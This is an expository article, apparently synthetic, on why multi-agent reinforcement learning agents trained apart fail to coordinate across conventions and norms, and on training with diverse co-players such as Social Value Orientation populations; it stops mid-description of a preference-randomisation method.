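# Training agents with diverse co-players so that they cope with unfamiliar norms

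## Background: conventions, norms and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to what the others do, and a group that trains together usually develops its own habits, such as who gives way to whom and what counts as a provocation. These habits work well within the group but can fail badly with agents from another group, whose habits formed separately. One proposed remedy is to train each agent with many different co-players, the other agents in its episodes, so that no single set of habits is enough. The proposal draws on reinforcement learning, game theory and the philosophy of social conventions.

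### Several learners in one environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent gathers experience in episodes, which are runs of the task, and the environment resets after each one.

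For several agents the usual model is the Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, treat as the common framework for the whole field. The game is always in some state. Every agent picks an action, the combination of actions fixes the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives a reward of its own. What agent *i* tries to maximise is its expected total reward:

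Vᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

Here π₁ to πₙ are the policies of the *n* agents, rᵢ(t) is agent *i*'s reward at step *t*, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance events. The left-hand side shows that an agent's value depends on every agent's policy, so one cannot judge how good a policy is without knowing the other agents' policies.

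While the agents learn, the problem each one faces keeps changing because the others' policies change too. An agent often sees only part of the state, and it never sees its co-players' policies. But a policy that takes the history of the episode as input can act differently with different co-players, depending on what they have done so far, while the network's weights stay fixed.

### Where interests partly conflict

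Du and colleagues sort multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, while in a competitive game one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two kinds of mixed-motive game require different skills.

In a social dilemma, everyone can see what cooperation would be, but each player has a reason to avoid it. In an example by the economist Robert Sugden, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two academics swap houses for a sabbatical. Each can keep the other's house in order or leave it a mess. If both take care, each gets 2. If only one does, the careless one gets 3 and the careful one 0. If neither does, both get 0. Du and colleagues give the general conditions in terms of four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P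 for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R > T + S, and players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The house swap meets these conditions, with greed as the only temptation. In longer games, where "cooperating" means a whole course of behaviour, researchers apply the same inequalities to the total rewards of cooperative and defecting policies.

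The other kind has several good outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call such games bargaining problems. They define a bargaining problem as a game with more than one Pareto-optimal equilibrium, which the players rank differently. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own policy alone, and an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Two players who are both willing to cooperate can still end up with nothing in these games, because each cooperates in its own way.

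### Bach or Stravinsky

The simplest bargaining problem with no obvious solution is a lopsided version of an old game-theory example. Two players each choose between a Bach concert (B) and a Stravinsky concert (S). Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather attend either concert together than go alone. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
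|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, and there is a reasonable case for each. Both playing B gives the larger total payoff, 5 rather than 4, while both playing S gives the worse-off player more, 2 rather than 1. A third option is that the players could toss a coin they can both see and both play whichever action it selects.

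| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always S | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The coin maximises the product of the two expected payoffs, the criterion that John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. It also gives each player three quarters of its maximum payoff (3 out of 4, and 1.5 out of 2). Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining solution requires these fractions to be equal.

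Comparing the sums or minimums of the payoffs doesn't settle whether B or S is better, because both comparisons assume that a point means the same to both players, and nothing in the game establishes that. With the original payoffs, B has the larger sum and S has the better minimum. If we multiply all of player 2's payoffs by three, which doesn't change how player 2 should play, S has the larger sum (8 against 7) and B has the better minimum (3 against 2).

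The example depends on the asymmetry of the payoffs. In the ordinary version, with payoffs (3,2) and (2,3), a fair coin gives both players 2.5 on average, and Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard recommends it. Impartial standards can also rule out some equilibria. If the two choices paid (15,10) and (1,11), insisting on the second would look clearly unreasonable, since it has a smaller total, a worse minimum and more inequality. With (4,1) and (2,2), impartial standards don't settle the choice in either way, so two developers who both mean to be fair could build agents that never choose the same concert.

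### Conventions and norms

Suppose a group has played this game for a long time and always plays B. Playing B is a convention, because the group has settled on it from among several workable patterns of joint behaviour. In the classic analysis, the philosopher David Lewis (1969) described a convention as an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, everyone drives on the right because everyone else does, and everyone would gladly drive on the left if the others did. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of saying "hello" into a telephone, and distinguishes conventions by the fact that people reproduce them because of precedent.

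Lewis's players reason about what others know and expect, but learning agents can reach a convention without doing so. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) placed 24 agents in a grid world with berries of five colours. An agent received a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and favourites differed between agents. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, so the agents could all gain by replanting the whole field in any single colour. They established conventions without planning, by gradually updating the value of actions from experience. Some worked against their own favourite colour when coordination required it.

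A convention of this sort holds only if following it is in each member's immediate interest once the others follow it. The house swap doesn't meet that condition, because when everyone else is careful, a guest gets 3 for being careless and only 2 for being careful. Something else has to sustain careful behaviour, and the usual explanation is a sanction. If a careless guest can expect to lose more than 1 through complaints or a bad reputation, taking care becomes the better choice. A norm, in this sense, is a shared rule about acceptable behaviour together with the group's response to violations.

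Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, argue that norms can stabilise cooperation in a social dilemma by changing the reward for defection, and can also select one equilibrium among several. In their simulations, agents sanction each other by zapping them with a beam, and every agent learns of every zapping. Each agent trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the group will punish, and has a built-in motive to punish accordingly. Norms emerged, but the built-in motive contributed a good deal, because punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward and agents that maximise only their own reward may leave it to others.

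The distinction between conventions and norms is less sharp than these examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports evidence that some norms operate without sanctions. In Cristina Bicchieri's account, believing that others expect them to comply can be enough to make people do so. Margaret Gilbert and others argue, against Lewis, that it is essential to conventions that people *should* follow them. Lewis himself thought that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach those who break them.

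Research on learning agents mostly includes sanctions in the definition of a norm. Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of compliant policies, a rule for detecting deviations, and a set of punishment policies to follow when a deviation occurs. Bach or Stravinsky is a borderline case under this definition. One norm for the repeated game is "play B, and if the other player deviates, go on playing B". The punishment is identical to the ordinary behaviour, because a player who deviates already gets 0. An outsider used to playing S would find it hard to tell whether the group is punishing it or playing as usual.

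### Ways to train and to test

Whether an agent copes with such a group depends on whom it met in training. Four terms describe the possibilities.

*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the agents it trained alongside. It takes the fewest resources because it needs no outside partners, but the agent learns to deal only with behaviour that its own training produced. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play often leads to an arbitrary convention that works only among agents trained together.

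*Population play* draws the players of each episode from a population of agents, which may keep learning or stay fixed. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) describes a version in which several groups train in parallel from different random starting points, and a learner's co-players use the latest policy of a randomly chosen group. In *PopGen* (2026), the learner trains with partners that are fixed programs.

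In *cross-play*, researchers pair agents that trained separately and record their scores. The results form a table with one row and one column per training run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses the average of the off-diagonal entries as the cross-play score. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, a pair that learned B scores (4,1) on the diagonal and a pair that learned S scores (2,2), while every mixture of the two scores 0. Norm brittleness means performing well with agents that share one's norm but poorly with agents that follow another, and experiments have found it well beyond this toy case.

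In most studies, agents described as separately trained come from a single program run several times with different random seeds. Ideally, they would come from developers who had worked independently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared varying only the seeds with a stricter test that also varied implementation details. It found that varying only the seeds was a reasonable substitute for Other-Play, the one algorithm it examined.

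A *best response* is the policy that earns an agent the most against given co-players. Player 1's best response is B if player 2 plays B more than a third of the time, while player 2's is B only if player 1 plays B more than two thirds of the time. When the co-player comes from a population, the best response is the policy with the highest average earnings over that population. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) note in *ConventionPlay* that such a policy may earn less with a particular partner than a specialist for that partner would, because the agent needs time to find out which partner it has.

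### The remedy and the question it raises

The remedy is to train each agent with co-players drawn at random each episode from a population whose members behave differently, for instance because they give different weight to others' reward. An agent that has met only B-players has no reason to learn anything except B. One that meets B-players and S-players equally often gets nothing from half of its episodes if it always plays the same way, so it can gain by paying attention to how its co-players behave. Du and colleagues name exposure to sufficiently diverse behaviour during training as a core challenge in building agents that can cooperate with strangers, including those with unfamiliar conventions.

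However, training with varied co-players can produce two quite different agents. Suppose player 1 trains in episodes of ten undiscounted rounds with a population in which half the members always play B and half always play S. It could learn a conditional policy, which behaves differently with different co-players according to what they do. For example, it could open with B and then copy the co-player's last move. This earns 40 with a B-player and 18 with an S-player, an average of 29. It earns nothing in the first round with an S-player because it doesn't yet know which type it has met. Player 1 could instead learn an averaged policy, which treats all co-players alike, in the way that earns the most on average over the training mix. Here that means always playing B, which earns 40 with a B-player and 0 with an S-player, an average of 20.

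The conditional policy earns more here only because an episode has ten rounds. With a single round, there would be no history to react to, and the averaged policy would be the best response. The averaged policy can also fail in a way that its training score would not reveal. Player 2, trained without memory on the same even mix, does best by always playing S. If this agent is paired with player 1's averaged policy, they earn 0 in every round, even though both were trained with diverse partners. Copying can fail too. If player 1 opens with B, player 2 opens with S and each then copies the other's last choice, they swap concerts every round and never meet. The benefit of a varied population therefore depends on whether training produces a policy that recognises and follows a group's norm or one that settles on a single compromise for everybody.

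## How agents trained apart come to fail together

### A population settles on one colour

The berry game in Köster and colleagues (2020) shows how a group of learners can lock itself into one convention. Every episode starts with 685 berry bushes, 137 in each of five colours. An agent can eat ripe berries, replant unripe ones in any colour, or zap another agent, which removes it from the game for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps. Berries of a given colour ripen much faster as that colour spreads, so the field is most productive in the five states where every bush is the same colour.

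All five are equilibria, even for agents that would prefer a different colour. Let F(m) be the output of a colour that covers a share m of the field. In a one-colour field, an agent that converts a small share d to its favourite colour gains F(d) from the new berries and loses F(1) − F(1 − d) from the old ones. Replanting pays only if a favourite berry is worth more than t times as much as one of the dominant colour, where

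t = [F(1) − F(1 − d)] / F(d)

For example, if F grew with the cube of the share and one agent could convert 5% of the field, t would be about 1,140. The ratio was only 2 in most of the experiments.

The simulated agents behaved accordingly. When the field started all yellow and the 24 agents were evenly split between four favourite colours, they learned to leave it yellow. Even when all the agents preferred red, they did not turn a yellow field red, although each would have earned twice as much per berry.

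Reaching a convention from a mixed field is harder. Four groups of equal size kept replanting each other's berries and zapping each other, and they harvested little. A convention could emerge when one group was larger than the others. In one long training run, 11 agents preferred red and the other groups had 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group planted its own colour at first, but the blue group later began planting red, followed by the yellow group. The total amount of planting fell throughout, which suggests that the agents were undoing less of each other's work. As red spread, planting it brought more reward than before, and each network gradually moved towards the more rewarding behaviour.

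The resulting conventions were incomplete. Even agents with identical tastes stopped planting once one colour covered about 58% of the field, because each did better by harvesting and leaving the planting to others. When the four groups were equal in size, the colour that Köster and colleagues had made brightest on the screen became dominant, even though brightness had no effect on the rewards.

Another experiment used a form of population play with 12 trained networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. The 24 players in each episode were drawn from these networks at random, with replacement. An agent that noticed the mix of preferences could have supported whichever colour had the most backers in that episode. Instead, the agents developed a convention across episodes and did not switch quickly within one. They may have had little reason to, since an average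 draw contained ten agents that preferred red and only six that preferred blue, so planting red was usually the right choice. Still, the result shows that random sampling of co-players does not by itself produce a conditional policy.

### Separately trained agents in bargaining games

All the agents in a berry field trained together, so the experiment could not show what happens when two conventions meet. Nor can an agent's score with its training partners. Sriraman and colleagues make this point with a definition. Let J(π, π′) be the score of a pair with policies π and π′. If the two policies belong to different conventions, then

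J(π, π′) ≤ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − δ

where δ is the minimum loss from a mismatch. Both policies can have the same excellent score in self-play, and the loss appears only when someone pairs them.

Stastny and colleagues measured such losses in 2021, using four two-player games that separate social dilemmas from bargaining problems.

| Game | What the players do | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
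|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Repeatedly cooperate or defect | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid, earning 1 per coin but losing 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of one's own colour | Yes | No |
| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Repeatedly choose a concert, with payoffs (4,1) and (2,2) for matching | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Collect some coins jointly and others alone | Yes | Yes |

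In the last game, two coins appear at a time. The players can take a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "Disagreement coin". The pair earns the largest total by always taking Cooperation coins. If the players also care about equality, the one who benefits less should sometimes get to take a Disagreement coin.

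The agents learned with one of two algorithms, both designed to encourage cooperation. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how changing its own policy will alter the other player's next learning step, and nobody tells it which outcomes are fair. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT(w), the designer chooses a welfare function w, a formula for how good an outcome is for the pair. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises w and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. During play, it compares what the other player earned with what that player would have earned by cooperating, and punishes for a while if it detects defection. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, the sum of the rewards and the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

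A single welfare function would have been a biased judge of the results, so they used a normalised score:

score(π) = max over w in W of [ w(π) − w(d) ] / [ max w − w(d) ]

Here π is the pair's joint behaviour, W is the set of welfare functions in the experiment, d is the outcome when cooperation fails, and max w is the highest value of w that any pair could reach. In Bach or Stravinsky, a pair that always plays B scores 5/5 = 1 when welfare is the sum of payoffs. A pair that always plays S scores only 4/5 by that measure, but it scores 1 under the welfare function that penalises inequality, if the penalty is heavy enough to make S the best outcome. The formula takes the higher score, so a pair can score 1 by following either norm. A pair that never attends the same concert scores 0.

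Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In both bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they shared a welfare function and steeply when they did not. The LOLA agents in Bach or Stravinsky are the most informative case because nobody had given them different ideas of fairness. They settled on B in some training runs and on S in others, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

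For amTFT(w) in the bargaining Coin Game, the scores were as follows. Rows give one player's welfare function and columns the other's.

| | Sum | Sum with inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **Sum with inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

When one player aimed for equal rewards and the other for the largest total, the mismatch destroyed most of the benefit, but it destroyed hardly any when the players' roles were swapped. This is probably because Cooperation coins reward one role more than the other. If the player who gains less from them aims for equality, it takes Disagreement coins that its partner's norm doesn't allow it to have. A player in that role who aims only for the largest total leaves those coins alone, so it doesn't violate its partner's norm.

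The evidence from LOLA is weaker in this game. Most runs ended close to the egalitarian outcome, so sorting them by welfare function made little difference to the scores. On the other hand, the agents failed even though each had full knowledge of the other's rewards, which independent developers could not rely on.

### Mistaking disagreement for defection

In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, an amTFT(w) agent that plays B does not interpret the other agent's S as defection. It has no way of responding to a different norm, so it keeps playing B.

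In the bargaining Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues observed a more damaging reaction. Suppose the player who gains less takes a Disagreement coin, as its norm allows. Its partner, which maximises the sum of their rewards, calculates that the player earned more this way than by cooperating, so it classifies the move as defection and switches to its punishment policy. It can punish by waiting, since nobody can pick up a Cooperation coin alone. The player that took the coin then loses the benefits of cooperation for pursuing an outcome that an impartial observer could defend.

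Punishing defection works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defection is good evidence of selfishness. In a bargaining problem, however, an agent that appears to defect may be cooperating by another standard.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that the damage can be permanent in a repeated game. In their proof, each player follows its own norm until the other departs from it, then always plays whatever action most limits the other's payoff. If the players share a norm, the punishment never starts, so this policy is as good as any other by its own welfare function. When their norms conflict, one player's normal behaviour eventually violates the other's norm and triggers punishment. The punishment violates the first player's norm, so that player retaliates, and neither ever stops. The proof assumes that the norms prescribe definite actions and that each player would do better under its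 preferred norm than under punishment. The agents in the experiments punished only for limited periods. Making them check for another acceptable norm before punishing improved their scores but made them easier to exploit.

### Diplomacy without human teachers

The same problem appeared in a much larger game at about the same time. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they cannot exchange messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play, with no records of human games. In a two-player version, where the players' interests are completely opposed, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players.

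The seven-player results were very different. The researchers tested whether an agent fits into an established group by placing one copy of it among six copies of another agent. If all seven performed equally well, the single agent would get one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, had learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
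| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The first two rows could partly reflect a difference in strength. The last two are harder to explain that way, because a player that was merely stronger should have scored above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one, yet each player did badly as the outsider. The paper's explanation is that allies must often agree on which unit attacks and which supports it, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. Several arrangements may work equally well, but allies that expect different ones fail to coordinate.

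Human data changed which group the agent could do well with, but did not remove the problem. An agent that started from human games and then improved by a similar method scored 36.3% among six SearchBots and only 3.2% among six DORAs.

The next step was to keep the agent close to human play throughout training. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, which grew as its policy moved away from one that imitated people. They varied the weight of the penalty during training so that the agent learned to expect players who stuck to human habits to different degrees. They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, with one AI agent and six people in each game. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games.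 One version of the new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and came first. The margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA was clear. This method requires records of how the group plays, which an agent entering an unfamiliar group doesn't have.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Agents can score poorly in cross-play because their conventions clash, or because an unfamiliar partner leads them into situations they never saw in training, where they may play badly. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes a way to tell these causes apart in a cooperative cooking game. Ten agents train only in self-play, but their episodes begin in situations taken from games between different agents. Since the agents never train together, they can't form a shared convention, so any improvement in cross-play has to come from being more familiar with those situations.

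Separate training doesn't always cause failure. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, both in completing their drives and in driving realistically. All five runs used the same training method, so the result is weaker evidence about how cars from different companies would drive together.

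Language models approximate independent developers more closely. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them in a game with two moves, too short for an agent to reach unfamiliar situations. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. She can switch on a light or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, or end the game with 1 point for the pair. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

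Players can use either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog" perfectly well if they agree on which. Without an agreement, guessing from the light yields 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. The prompts told the models that they would be paired with independently developed agents. Even so, in one game Google's Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light for a cat after acknowledging that the choice was arbitrary, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated "light on means dog" as the natural reading.

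Newer models did not reliably do better. The table shows how often each one removed the wall when playing Alice, at three settings for how much it reasoned first.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy. It acted as if the two copies were sure to share a convention, though they often didn't.

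Hayler and colleagues found a simple fix for this game, instructing the models to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one. All four models in one test then removed the wall every time. But the instruction hurt performance when a convention would have been useful. In a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a code, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score when playing with itself fell from 95.8 to 50, because it took the safe option in every round.

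These players had identical interests, and there is less evidence on language models in mixed-motive games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four older open-weight models in games of 50 rounds in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. When asked for a move without reasoning first, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation ended when any of them was paired with the smallest model, which defected. The larger models were responding to real defection, not misunderstanding a norm. However, their cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and disappeared when neutral labels replaced them. Agents could therefore behave differently just because their developers describe a game differently.

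Repeated contact does not necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players take turns describing ambiguous figures for their partner to identify. Each of ten figures came up five times, and after every turn both players saw whether the guess was right. Between the first ten turns and the last ten, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 agents. Pairs of one person and one agent started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

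People mostly used short analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater, while GPT-5 gave long geometric descriptions. GPT-5 kept more of a description's wording if it had worked with another GPT-5, but success made no significant difference to how much it kept with human partners. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use brief analogies, and its messages became about as short as people's. Accuracy improved a little, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still did clearly worse than pairs of people.

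## Populations whose members have different social preferences

Training co-players several times with different random seeds produces some variety in their behaviour, but researchers don't choose what kind. They have more control if they give the co-players different social preferences. If some members of a population are trained to maximize only their own reward and others are trained to also benefit the rest of the group, they should learn different behaviour, and an agent that trains among them will meet both selfish and generous co-players.

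### Social Value Orientation

Psychologists use the term Social Value Orientation (SVO) for how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a quantity that a learning agent can use. They start with the reward angle, which describes the division of reward between agent *i* and the other players:

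θ(R) = arctan( r̄ / rᵢ )

Here rᵢ is agent *i*'s reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it earns nothing while they earn something. An agent's SVO, written θ_SVO, is its target for this angle. The agent learns to maximise

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · | θ_SVO − θ(R) |

where w sets how much a departure from the target costs. Suppose an agent earns 4 and the others earn 2 on average. The reward angle is arctan(2/4), or 26.6°. If the agent's SVO is 75°, it misses its target by 48.4°, or 0.845 radians. With w = 0.2, its utility is 4 − 0.2 × 0.845, or about 3.83.

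Later work with SVO agents uses a weighted sum in place of the penalty:

Uᵢ = rᵢ · cos θ_SVO + r̄ · sin θ_SVO

For the same agent, this gives 4 × 0.259 + 2 × 0.966, or about 2.97. An agent with an SVO of 0° would get 4, its own reward, and one with an SVO of 90° would get 2, the others' average.

A change can count as an improvement under one formula but not under the other. Suppose an agent with an SVO of 45° earns 4 while the others' average rises from 4 to 6. The weighted sum rises from 5.66 to 7.07, but the penalty version falls slightly because the division is no longer equal, which moves the reward angle from 45° to 56.3°. The penalty depends only on how the players divide the reward, so an altruist with an SVO of 90° that earns nothing incurs no penalty even if the others earn almost nothing.

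The weighted sum shows how a social preference changes a game. In the house swap, a guest who is careless when their partner is careful gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. If both are careful, each gets 2. Being careful is the better choice when 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ > 3 cos θ, which is true for any SVO above 26.6°, so a moderate concern for the other person is enough to remove the dilemma.

In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, both matching outcomes are equilibria for every SVO from 0° to 90°, because going to different concerts gives both players 0. With payoffs of (4,1) for B and (2,2) for S, player 1 prefers B if its SVO is below 63.4° and S if it is above. Varying SVO changes how willing agents are to cooperate and which agreement they prefer, but it does not determine which convention a group adopts. A population with a wide range of SVOs could still share a single convention.

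### HarvestPatch and Cleanup

McKee and colleagues tested SVO agents in two mixed-motive games. In both, five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. They can also fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50 and their own by 1.

In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches. A new apple can appear only if others remain nearby, so a patch never regrows once someone eats its last apple. The group does best if everyone leaves the last apple in each patch, but a player gains immediately by eating it.

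In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard near a river that gradually fills with pollution. The apples grow more slowly as the pollution builds up, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Since everyone benefits from a clean river, each player would rather let someone else clean it.

Each population had 30 agents with separate policies, and every agent kept the same SVO throughout training. Each episode used five agents drawn at random. For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations: four with every SVO at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, four for each combination of five means and four standard deviations (from 5.6° to 11.3°) of the normal distributions that the SVOs came from.

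The table gives the average results at the end of training. Equality runs from 0, when one agent receives all the reward, to 1, when all agents receive the same amount.

| Population | Mean SVO | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
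| Uniform | 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The selfish populations (0°) zapped each other constantly at first. They learned to stop, but not to spare the last apples reliably or to keep the river clean.

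SVO also produced differences within a population. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population per game, whose SVOs had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher SVOs ate fewer last apples and kept further away from other players, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and more often set off for the river while there were still apples in view. The agents differed in how much they cooperated, but there is no sign that they followed rival conventions.

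### Why uniform altruists split into workers and takers

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the largest total reward but had the lowest equality score, because most agents worked for the group while a few collected the apples and received most of the reward.

McKee and colleagues explain this as resolving a conflict between identical preferences. An agent's reward angle is above 45° only if it earns less than the others' average, which cannot be true of all five players at once. If they share equally, each misses a target of 90° by 45°, for a group total of 225°. If one player takes everything, the other four meet their targets exactly and only the taker misses, by 90°. Most agents can therefore satisfy their social preference if one agent acts against its own and takes the reward.

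The agents kept these roles however much the group's make-up changed between episodes. Fixed roles are fragile when the program draws groups at random. If 6 of the 30 agents were takers, for example, about 30% of groups would contain none, and nobody would collect the apples that the workers had made possible. An agent with a conditional policy would start collecting apples when it saw that nobody else was doing so. There are 142,506 ways to choose five agents from 30, but meeting so many combinations did not make the altruists flexible. Köster and colleagues' berry agents, which also trained in randomly drawn groups, had failed to adjust to the mix of preferences in each episode too.

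### The claim that mixed populations learn more general policies

A large total return can hide extreme inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, which show how well a typical agent does. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2 (p = 0.020). They concluded that diverse populations produce more general policies.

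The medians support this in a limited sense. An agent that can both contribute and collect is more general than one that can do only one, and a high median suggests that fewer agents have specialised. But McKee and colleagues measured returns inside the populations where the agents had trained, so an agent could earn a good return through habits that work only with its 29 training partners. Only a test with strangers could rule out norm brittleness. Later researchers came closer to such a test by training separate learners as best responses to SVO agents.

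The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of average altruism. The most successful mixed populations had a mean SVO of 75°, but no uniform population was tested at 75°. The nearest was at 90°, where the pressure to specialise is greatest. If all five players had an SVO of 75°, four of them could hit their target exactly while each earned about a twelfth as much as the fifth, whereas at 90° those four would have to earn nothing. Even without diversity, a uniform population at 75° might therefore have had a better median than the pure altruists.

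In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean SVO of 75° earned 86% of the total reward of all 80 populations, while those with means of 15°, 30° and 45° earned almost nothing. An SVO below 45° would have been very rare in the successful populations, so they were not mixtures of selfish and generous agents.

Uniform and mixed populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where both have the same mean. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764 and the uniform ones 666, but the standard deviation among the mixed populations was 236. In Cleanup, both earned very little (6.3 and 1.1). Equality was slightly lower in the mixed populations in HarvestPatch and clearly lower in Cleanup.

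Comparing mixed populations with narrower and wider spreads of SVO is another test of whether diversity has an effect. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a somewhat higher median when the mean SVO was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). Cleanup showed no clear effect (p = 0.30). The evidence that diversity itself helped is therefore weak, while the evidence that a high mean SVO helped is much stronger. Every population in the comparison had 30 members, so the experiment could not test whether population size matters.

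### Preferences that change every episode

An agent in these populations has the same SVO for its whole life. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead gave agents new preferences in every episode and made them unsure what those preferences were. His method has three steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program divides the players into groups at random. A group can have a single member.
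2. For each player, it draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for every member of the group, including the player itself, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The player's training reward is the weighted sum of the members' rewards.
3. Each player sees the weights with random noise added. The program draws the amount of noise separately for every player, and a player knows how noisy its own information is.

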